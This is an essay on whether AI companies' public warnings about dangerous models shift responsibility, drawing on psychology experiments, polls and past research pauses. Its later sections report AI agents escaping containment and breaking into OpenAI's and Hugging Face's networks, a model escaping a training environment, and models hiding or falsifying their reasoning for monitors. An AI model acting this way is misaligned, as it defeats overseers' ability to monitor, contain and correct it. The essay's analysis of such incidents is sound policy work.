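Psychologists had studied the same problem before Diekmann. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. One speaker, actually a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. Among students who thought no one else could hear, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62 percent when they thought one other person could hear, and to 31 percent when they thought four others could.

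Each listener felt less need to act when others were present, but the victim's chances of getting help barely changed. If listeners decide independently, the chance that nobody helps is 15 percent with one listener who has an 85 percent chance of helping, about 14 percent with two at 62 percent each, and about 16 percent with five at 31 percent each. The formula instead predicts that the victim's chances get worse as the number of listeners grows. *Procedurally Rational Volunteers* argues more generally that this prediction lacks empirical support.

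Later research makes the bystander effect look weaker still in obvious emergencies. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled data from experiments with more than 7,000 participants in total. They found that people were less likely to help when others were present, but the difference shrank when the situation was clearly dangerous. A 2020 study by Richard Philpot and colleagues used security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and help was more likely when more people were there.

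People who receive a warning about an AI model may not be sure that there is an emergency, and they usually can't see what the other recipients are doing. This makes the warning more like the voice on the intercom than a street fight, where people can easily recognise the emergency and see whether anyone has intervened. A developer could make inaction visible by publishing a list of the people it told and updating the list with what each of them did.

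### What the public wants and what it does

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI to slow down. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful AI development, and two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). The following May, 71 percent of Americans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

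Many would also support a pause. Common Dreams reported in September 2026 that 68 percent of likely voters backed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. But the respondents had probably heard little from the bill's opponents, and support for a proposal often falls once a campaign against it begins.

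It isn't clear that companies' warnings created the public's wish to slow AI down. Public Citizen (2026), a group that campaigns for regulation, cites an August 2023 poll in which 72 percent of voters already preferred to slow it down. In another poll, in March 2026, 66 percent of Americans agreed that AI needed to slow down. The questions and samples differed, so this doesn't show that support fell. The 71 percent recorded in May, a month after the Mythos announcement, isn't a clear increase either.

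Americans have become more negative about AI in other ways. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled after improving for two years, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that more people now expect AI to do harm than good in their daily lives. Yet Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey in which 72 percent of adults had tried at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024. Some might have used AI even more without the warnings, but there is no sign of a boycott.

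Nobody seems to have measured whether a company's warning changed anyone's vote or purchases, or caused a law to pass. The bills that appeared in Congress in the autumn followed both the companies' warnings and the Hugging Face break-in, so it is hard to know which influenced lawmakers.

People may be more willing to resist something in their own neighbourhood. YouGov (2026) found that 60 percent of Americans would oppose a data centre in their community. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that offered a neutral option, 49 percent were opposed and 30 percent were neutral. Residents who worry about electricity bills can object to a data centre at a planning meeting, but there is no such meeting for a training run.

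The Annenberg researchers concluded that the public was waiting to see what politicians would do. The Fox News poll found little agreement on who should regulate AI. If politicians are waiting for voters to make regulating AI a priority, both could keep waiting even though most people want the same thing.

### Whether people believe the warnings

A company that says its model is too good at hacking to release is also advertising the model, so some people suspect that such warnings are marketing. The suspicion is reasonable, because making its technology sound powerful can help a developer attract investors, customers and talented engineers.

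There is some evidence against it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cites a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his gloomy predictions, presumably because they didn't think the warnings were good for business. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible. But a warning could put off some customers and still impress governments or recruits, so the investors' complaints don't settle what the company intended.

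A company's warning can be true and still be good advertising, so outside checks such as the AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview are a better guide to its accuracy than the company's motives.

People may stop acting on even honest warnings if nothing seems to follow them. Suppose a hospital can prevent an attack that would cost it $2 million by taking its computers offline for a day, which costs $50,000. Going offline is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 2.5 percent. If one warning in a hundred comes before a real attack, and the hospital can't tell which one, it will save money by ignoring them all. More specific warnings would help, because the hospital could then respond only to those about software it uses.

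After the attacks of September 2001, the US government introduced a five-colour scale to tell the public how serious the threat of terrorism was. In its first two years, the level went up and down five times between yellow and orange. At a House of Representatives hearing, a speaker complained that the system seemed to be "losing both its credibility and its audience".

*Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007) explains what went wrong with the alerts. The national government couldn't order states, cities and businesses to take precautions, so it had to convince them that the precautions were worth the cost. It could have shared the information behind each alert, or built enough trust that people would act without seeing it. It did neither, and people increasingly saw the alerts as politically manipulated.

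AI companies are in a similar position when they announce a danger without giving details. They can't always publish the evidence, because it might help attackers, so they need a track record that gives people reason to trust them. They could build one by predicting what should happen if a warning is right, such as how soon rivals will have the same capability, and later publishing how the prediction turned out.

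The former cybersecurity chief fears that people will dismiss the warnings anyway. Officials had signs of danger before the September 2001 attacks, engineers warned about the space shuttle Challenger, and analysts predicted that a tsunami could overwhelm the nuclear plant at Fukushima. These examples show that ignoring a warning can be disastrous, but they don't show how often warnings are right, since people rarely remember the ones that turned out to be wrong.

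According to *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, the colour-coded alerts barely changed what members of the public did, but they had more influence on emergency services and government agencies, whose job was to respond.

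## When disclosure becomes responsibility laundering

A company that publishes a warning about a model that can hack knows that most readers can do little about it. It may publish anyway because people deserve to know, or so that it can later say everybody knew. Critics who suspect it of preparing an excuse accuse it of responsibility laundering.

"Transparency washing" is a looser charge than responsibility laundering. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes it as pursuing transparency without achieving any real improvement. But a sincere warning can also fail to improve anything, so the charge doesn't distinguish honest failure from bad faith. Rubel, Castro and Pham define laundering more precisely in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*.

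### A department chair and her committee

The three philosophers imagine a university department chair who wants to get rid of phlogiston studies. (Early chemists thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston.) She has the authority to do it herself, but some of her colleagues would be furious. So she leaves the decision to a committee and fills it with people she knows want the subject gone. When its supporters complain, she replies that the committee decided.

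On their account, a person launders her agency if five things are true:

1. She is morally responsible for some matter.
2. She makes sure that something or somebody else, such as a committee or a computer program, helps to cause what happens.
3. She implies that this other party has qualities that matter morally, such as being neutral or reliable.
4. She thereby hides how far she caused the result herself.
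5. Because of this, she doesn't properly account for what happened.

The last condition matters most, because Rubel and colleagues think that being responsible for something means owing other people an explanation of your reasons. They compare the chair with another who also expects a committee to drop the subject, but appoints it because she believes her colleagues should decide. The second chair only has to explain why she appointed a committee, and she can do that honestly.

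### What changes when the device is a disclosure

Most of their real cases involve algorithms that perform part of the task. Houston's schools used a program to rate teachers and dismissed many of those with low ratings, so the program helped determine who lost a job. By contrast, an official who takes a phone call about a model doesn't help run it.

The condition about causing the result therefore needs rewriting. The official's failure to stop the company helps explain the attack on the hospital if she had the power to intervene, but not otherwise, so the original definition wouldn't cover disclosure to a powerless official, which seems the worst case. A disclosure should meet the condition if the company makes the recipient appear to have contributed to the outcome.

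Merely appearing to hand over a decision can shift blame. *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013) describes a game in which one person decides how to divide money and others can punish unfairness. People who made a selfish choice through an intermediary were punished less than those who made it directly, even when the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. The intermediary was punished more than when the first person chose directly.

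The qualities that a company implies are also different. It implies that the official understands the danger, could step in and is content not to, but it doesn't need to present her as neutral. When a company says "We have briefed the relevant agencies", it suggests all three qualities, although it has reported only a meeting.

Unlike an algorithm, which can conceal facts, a disclosure reveals them, but readers may still overlook the company's decision. They learn that the model can break into browsers, but perhaps not that the company could have switched it off, or who chose to leave it on.

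Disclosure doesn't change the company's responsibility or its duty to explain itself. A company that says "We told the government" has explained what it did with the information, but not why it left the model running.

Surprise can also serve as an excuse. In 2017 journalists found that Facebook's automated system let them aim advertisements at a category of users called "Jew hater". Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, responded that the company had "never intended or anticipated" such use. Rubel and colleagues accept that this was true, but think it failed to explain why Facebook built an advertising system with so little human supervision. A developer can honestly say that it never intended or anticipated a surprising capability, but only about the time before it discovered the capability.

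AI developers can also use competition as an excuse. Uber encouraged drivers to work at times when it expected demand to push up fares. Travis Kalanick, then its chief executive, said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber had designed the fares, and the drivers it attracted made the higher fares less likely. An AI developer that blames competition for its speed has a similar problem, because its own releases are part of the competition its rivals face.

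### Failed warnings and lies

Suppose the company in the browser example expected the agency to act and gave it everything it asked for. After the attack on the hospital, the company explains why it left the model running. The warning failed and the explanation may be poor, but the company has not laundered its responsibility. Telling the agency that the model was off when it wasn't would have been a lie, but a company can launder its responsibility without lying. It can tell the exact truth to an agency that has no power to act and, after the attack, point out that the government had known for two weeks.

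The five conditions don't require intent. Rubel and colleagues hold that Facebook laundered its agency whether it knew about the problem or was merely careless. An executive could do the same in good faith, believing that the disclosure had settled the matter. A decision can also be right and still involve laundering, as when a judge imposes a fair sentence but explains it only by saying he agrees with a computer's risk score.

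In the case of Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a program's score predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, but required them to have independent reasons for the sentence. A developer could follow a similar rule. Its published reasons for continuing development should still make sense without any mention of whom it told about the capability.

### What disclosing does to the discloser

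Some experiments suggest that disclosure can make people behave worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 paper by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes one in which 147 students played a game with six jars of coins. Some students guessed how much money was in each jar, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. The others acted as advisers, who could examine the jar closely before suggesting a value to the guessers.

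In one group, advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when it was too high, which gave them a conflict of interest. The researchers disclosed this conflict to the guessers in only one of those two groups. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
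| Advice minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Guessers trusted the advice less, but not enough to offset this. The earnings differences between the hidden and disclosed groups narrowly missed statistical significance. People also tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes close to the truth by accident.

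A second study, with 261 people, avoided that problem by using local houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to disclose their conflict suggested $255,394.

There are two likely explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they hear. Or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which psychologists call *moral licensing*. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports mixed evidence for the first explanation, since some advisers toned down their advice after disclosing. It reports strong evidence for moral licensing, because participants thought it less unethical to mislead people after a disclosure.

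The advisers in those studies couldn't get rid of the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested what happens when they can. Advisers knew how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled in, while the people they advised saw only nine of the dots and had to guess the number. Those people earned $5 for guessing within ten of the right number, and advisers earned $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. Among 97 pairs with no way to avoid the conflict, disclosure again made the advice more inflated. It averaged 29 dots too high when the conflict was hidden and 92 too high when advisers disclosed it.

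The researchers then let advisers in 101 new pairs choose to earn $5 for an accurate guess instead. Of these advisers, 63 percent kept the conflict when nobody would find out, but only 33 percent did when they would have to disclose it. Advice averaged 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 with it, and the share of guessers who got the answer right rose from 14 to 35 percent. Most advisers who gave up the conflict cited ethical reasons, and they earned less on average than those who kept it.

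In a third experiment, 248 university alumni acted as advisers. When the conflict of interest would stay hidden, 39 percent accepted it, compared with 16 percent when they had to disclose it. When they could choose whether to disclose, but knew the person they advised would notice if they didn't, 23 percent accepted it. So the prospect of disclosing can improve conduct even when disclosure is voluntary.

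### From coin jars to companies

A developer resembles the advisers who had a choice, because it can pause. But its executives may believe that pausing would let a worse developer take the lead. If so, they may feel more like the advisers who couldn't avoid their conflict of interest, and having warned everyone may make them more comfortable continuing.

Timing matters too. Sah and Loewenstein's advisers knew before they chose how to earn their money that they would have to disclose. But a developer that finds a surprising capability has already trained the model. A law could provide the same benefit by requiring the developer to publish every later decision to keep using or releasing the model, along with the names of the people who approved it. Those people would then know before deciding that outsiders would learn what they chose.

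These experiments all tested individuals with a few dollars at stake, not companies. The participants disclosed a motive, whereas a developer usually discloses a danger and says less about how much money it would lose by stopping. Companies also have reputations to protect, but that doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers with reputations at stake and still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make conflicts of interest worse.

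The encouraging results may not carry over either. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that somebody is lying. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could reduce or increase bias, depending on whether advisers thought their setting called for putting clients or themselves first. A developer's culture might therefore matter more than its disclosure policy. These experiments are a reason to check whether a company becomes less careful after a warning, but they don't show that it will.

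### Five questions to ask about a warning

Outsiders can't read executives' minds, so a useful test has to rely on things they can observe.

1. Can the recipient act?
2. Is there enough time?
3. Is the disclosure complete enough to act on?
4. Would the discloser obey an order to stop?
5. Does it support or oppose giving anybody the power to issue one?

If the recipient lacks the power, time or information to act, the disclosure doesn't relieve the company of its duty to reduce the danger, even if the warning was honest. The other two questions help show whether the company is treating the warning as a substitute for that duty.

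Companies' disclosures are often incomplete. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which compares how much AI companies disclose, found that they reveal less about risks than about capabilities. They often list their safeguards without saying how well these work. If a hospital learns only that a model can attack browsers and that the company has "mitigations", it can't tell whether to disconnect its computers.

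Almost any company would say it would obey a lawful order, so its response to a request it could legally refuse is more informative. American officials can mostly only make requests. A developer could promise in advance that if a named official asks, it will stop for long enough to let the official investigate. It could also say whether the promise covers training and internal deployment as well as release. A developer that would ignore such a request can't fairly blame the official for not stopping it.

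The question about political support is meant to detect a particular kind of bad faith. If a company tells an agency about a danger and then works to keep the agency powerless, it may later use the powerlessness it helped create as an excuse. Cigarette makers benefited from a similar combination of a warning label and a law that stopped states from demanding more.

### What companies have said about laws that could stop them

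The clearest early evidence comes from SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required them to be able to shut their models down, and let the attorney general seek court orders against violators.

OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that Congress should make such rules instead. Anthropic initially asked lawmakers to drop a proposed state agency and most enforcement that could take place before harm occurred. After lawmakers made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic was more supportive than OpenAI, but it had asked lawmakers to weaken the powers regulators would need to act early on a warning.

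Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, while OpenAI urged the governor to let companies satisfy state requirements by following federal or European ones. Support for SB 53 is weak evidence on the fifth question, because the law gives nobody the power to order a halt.

Political donations are another clue. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposed Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Brockman was spending his own money, so this doesn't prove the company's position. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

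A company can oppose a bill in good faith, because it thinks the bill is badly written or that fifty different state laws would be worse than one federal law. It can show its sincerity by saying which version it would accept. Its explanation becomes harder to believe if it always prefers a law that another legislature has yet to pass. The clause on emergency halt orders in the draft SAFE AI Act would be a good test, since a company could endorse it by name and ask for it to cover internal deployment.

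Support for regulation can also be self-serving, because a large company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But a power to halt models would protect people even if a company supported it for selfish reasons, as long as it applied to that company too.

### Pachocki's warning

OpenAI is a harder case for the test. On 6 September 2026, its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also published a progress report on automating its research, saying that experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August.

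The wording allows both, although they seem to contradict each other. Pachocki said that going at full speed would soon be irresponsible, not that it already was or that development had to stop.

His main evidence concerned checking models by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. OpenAI's tests showed that this method was becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, are getting better at manipulating that reasoning, and can do more without writing it out.

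He also said OpenAI kept building because powerful, aligned models will be necessary to defend against dangerous ones, and because he believed that automating AI research was the only way to stay at the front of the field. He added that speeding up this research wasn't necessarily the right thing for researchers to do collectively, and that the need for defence mustn't become an excuse for recklessness.

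| Question | How the essay fares |
|---|---|
| Can the recipient act? | Other developers can slow down. American officials mostly can't force them to. |
| Is there enough time? | Unclear, because "much longer" could mean months or years. |
| Is it complete enough? | It explains why monitoring is getting worse, but gives no measurements and no point at which OpenAI would stop. |
| Would OpenAI obey? | It promises to hold back further scaling "as needed", but OpenAI would judge the need. |
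| Does it support the missing power? | Yes. It calls for mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. |

On this evidence, the charge of laundering fails. Pachocki gave his reasons for continuing, asked for outside enforcement, and didn't suggest that publishing an essay had settled anything. OpenAI's progress report was also open about who was in charge. According to Fortune, it says that people still decide "whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

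But readers can judge OpenAI's later conduct against the essay. If the company's lobbyists fought a bill containing the standards its chief scientist wants, the essay would look like little more than cover. OpenAI couldn't easily dismiss the essay as one employee's opinion, because Altman publicly praised Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

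### The staff warnings of November 2026

Employees then gave a more alarming account. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for their monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

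The sources were anonymous and gave no test results, so outsiders can't judge how bad the problem was. The warnings still deserve some weight, because they came from many people who may have risked their careers. They also differ from a company's disclosure, because an engineer can't halt a training run, and the executives who can had apparently heard the concerns already. Employees told Mills they feared those executives would put profit ahead of safety.

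An engineer who warns a journalist about a model and then goes back to building it still has to explain that choice. She can refuse the work, but somebody else will probably do it, so she has much less control than the board over whether the model gets built.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. That doesn't answer employees who are worried about training or about what a model might do inside the company. Anthropic's spokesperson did address this, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models.

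Anthropic's answer is close to the opposite of laundering, since the company claims responsibility for the stages that outsiders can't see. That responsibility is hard to enforce. Anthropic said that it "may slow down or hold back" even to its own detriment, and pointed to its delay in training a recent model, but it didn't say which finding would make it stop.

### Karpf's objection to letting executives set the pace

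Dave Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, thinks it doesn't matter whether such statements are sincere. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to Amodei's September essay on slowing down. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. He expects proposals from the company winning the race to favour that company, and to change when they get in its way.

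Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators, which Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose huge fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill remind him more of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose false profits at the energy company Enron. He also asks who will pay the evaluators, and says that if they earn a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn, many will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs.

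METR's later work at Anthropic answers part of this. Its evaluators publicly disagreed with the company about whether its models might have crossed a warning threshold, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do. But they couldn't stop anything, so Karpf's point about force still holds. He is less convincing when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei has also called for binding laws.

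Medical research suggests another reason for Karpf's worry. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a study of more than 250 consultations with men who had early prostate cancer, for which surgery and radiation have similar results. When surgeons admitted a bias towards surgery, 71 percent of their patients chose it, compared with 26 percent of other surgeons' patients. The gap was much smaller in a randomised experiment with video clips, 74 percent against 65, but the admission still made people trust the surgeon's expertise more. An executive who speaks frankly about the dangers of AI might gain trust in the same way, and so have more influence over how governments respond to those dangers.

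### The case for warning people who can't act

The best defence of companies that warn while they build is that silence would be worse. People who can't stop a model can still prepare for it, tell somebody with more power, or use the warning later to hold the company to account. If developers expect critics to call every warning an excuse, they may decide to say nothing.

A warning may also lead legislators to create a power to act that its recipients lack. The first public totals of toxic emissions probably helped bring about the American air pollution law of 1990. When Pachocki wrote his essay, nobody in Washington could order a halt to a dangerous model, but by December there were several bills that would have created that power. It is uncertain how much the companies' warnings contributed to those bills, but legislators are unlikely to create a power to stop something they have never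 heard of.

Under this definition, a company isn't laundering responsibility if it gives its own reasons for continuing and doesn't shift responsibility to the people it told when something goes wrong. Even if the warning achieved little or nothing, the company hasn't avoided accounting for its decision.

I think this defence answers the charge of laundering, but it only shows that warning people is better than staying silent. A company that continues development while it warns people also has to explain why it didn't pause. The benefits of the warning can't explain that, because the company could have warned people and paused. If the goal is a new law, it also matters whether the law will take effect before the harm occurs.

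Accepting responsibility for a dangerous act doesn't make it safe. If a driver with faulty brakes promised to take the blame for any accident, her drive home would be just as dangerous.

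## Cases in which developers or scientists both told and stopped

Biologists have several times both announced a danger in their own research and stopped the research, and OpenAI did the same with its models in 2026. In the invented calculation, a pause and a warning removed more danger together than they would have separately, because each made the other more effective. These cases give some idea of whether that happens in practice.

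### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg put the experiment off. Two years later, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a much easier way to move genes between organisms, and many laboratories could soon do what Berg had postponed.

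In July 1974 Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight other scientists published a letter in *Science*. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They admitted that nobody had shown these experiments to be dangerous. They also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, to write safety rules.

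The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 150 people came, mostly scientists, with some lawyers and journalists. As far as anyone knows, no laboratory had broken the halt in the seven months since the letter. The delegates agreed that most of the experiments could restart if each laboratory matched its precautions to the danger. One new precaution was to use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. The delegates ruled out a few experiments for the time being. In June 1976 the NIH issued detailed guidelines that the researchers it funded had to follow.

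Stopping made the warning more credible, because several of the signatories were giving up experiments that they were better placed than anyone to do. The pause depended even more on the warning, since other laboratories would have done the same experiments within months if the eleven had quietly put their own work aside.

Disclosing the risks also let people outside science act. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT. A committee of residents questioned scientists for months, and in February 1977 the council let the work go ahead with extra safeguards. Unlike most people who hear about a dangerous AI model, the residents had a local government with authority over the laboratories.

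Everybody observed the halt, so no rival seems to have gained from it, but the guidelines that followed pushed some work elsewhere. By 1978 several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. The NIH required work with the natural human gene to be done in a maximum-security laboratory, so a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert took its experiment to Porton Down, a government research site in England, where it failed. Genentech, a company that Boyer had co-founded in 1976, won the race by building the gene chemically, which the guidelines restricted less, and they didn't bind private companies in any case.

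Some scientists, including James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regret the halt. The accidents they had feared never happened, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within about three years. But researchers learned that the work was fairly safe partly by doing it under precautions, and the halt delayed them by less than a year.

### Bird flu

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Both teams were testing whether this was possible, so the result was less surprising than an AI model gaining a skill its developers hadn't planned.

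In December 2011, an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments review it.

The halt was planned for sixty days, but in February participants at a World Health Organization meeting recommended extending it. In March the US government published a new policy for reviewing research that could be misused, and the advisory board changed its mind about the two papers after seeing revised versions. The journals published them in full in May and June. The halt lasted until 23 January 2013, just over a year.

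The researchers ended the pause themselves, declaring that it had served its purpose. They said work should restart only in countries that had settled their rules. The United States had not yet done so, so laboratories that depended on American money had to wait while some in Europe could begin. American officials published their funding rules the next month.

This pause did little to make a warning credible, because most of the researchers weren't giving one. They thought their experiments were safe and valuable, and they stopped to let a dispute subside. The publicity made the pause more useful, because officials in several countries knew they had limited time to write rules, and some wrote them.

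The rules didn't last. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. That halt lasted until December 2017, when officials adopted a new review process. In May 2025, more than thirteen years after the researchers first paused, President Trump ordered another halt, and the American government was still looking for rules it was satisfied with.

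### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things normally build their proteins and DNA from only one of them. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the other form. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might be very dangerous. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might miss it. The viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might miss it too. It could then spread through people, animals and plants.

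Some of the scientists had wanted to build a mirror cell. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one and gave up the project. She and her co-authors recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, or fund work to create them, unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe. They published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article so that other scientists could check their reasoning.

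The researchers working on mirror bacteria thought that creating one was at least ten years away, so they stopped far earlier than an AI developer that discovers a capability in a finished model. Nobody had to destroy anything or withdraw a product. Adamala's decision to stop made the warning more persuasive, because she was arguing against her own research. Without the warning, her decision would have achieved little, since another laboratory could have taken up the project without knowing why she had dropped it.

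Scientists have since argued about which mirror-life research to restrict, including at meetings in Paris in June 2025 and Manchester that September. Individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* that mirror organisms are a distant prospect and that restrictions shouldn't stop work on molecules. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life, but the committee can only advise governments.

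This halt has no end date and is still untested. It is easy to keep while mirror cells are too hard to make, but it will get harder to keep as work on mirror molecules makes mirror cells more feasible.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped the systems meant to contain them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and Hugging Face's. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its staff realised on 20 July that their tests were responsible, and the company announced this the next day.

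The company could have known much earlier. One of its teams had noticed agents misbehaving in similar ways in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how important those observations were. A company can't warn outsiders about a problem until the information has spread internally, which took about eight weeks in this case.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where the models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each job to decide whether it could restart. These measures were in addition to the two-week halt to reinforcement learning and the hold on its largest planned run. The finding about Astra on 7 August delayed more work. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that many Astra jobs were still on hold until they met the stricter security rules, and that it was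 giving priority to safety research.

The company used the time to build stronger barriers between its models and the internet, and it moved staff to security and alignment. It also extended its monitoring, in which automated systems look for dangerous behavior and alert staff. Staff must pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. A job that needs 1,000 chips to run a model needs about 200 more for the monitoring.

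The monitoring would probably have helped in July. OpenAI ran its new system on records of the incident and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But the company had improved the system using what it learned from the incident, so this test doesn't show how well the system would catch a different incident. The system also relies partly on reading models' written reasoning, a method that Pachocki warned was becoming less reliable.

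A less famous stop that summer was closer to the browser example. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's tests hadn't covered. OpenAI withdrew the model from the limited group of staff using it, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. The pause gave the company a way to look for the problem that had surprised it.

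The other August pauses ended less clearly. Around 20 August, Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). The hold on the largest run ended on 28 August, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. The existing version already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company planned to release it. A company that revises its rules while deciding when to end its pause may well decide correctly, but outsiders have little to check the decision against.

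Outside investigators could help confirm that the danger was real, but not that the pause had dealt with it. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' behavior on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI's planned fixes were outside the scope of their work. The investigators took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. When they pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more. METR acknowledged worrying that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and said this worry had affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions.

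### The September pause

On 20 September another OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted a chatbot on the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the new monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

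So the August work had made OpenAI much better at noticing problems, but the company had resumed training without a reliable way to stop them. This is fairly strong evidence that the first pause ended too early, or at least that OpenAI hadn't tested everything it was relying on. However, this escape was much less serious than July's.

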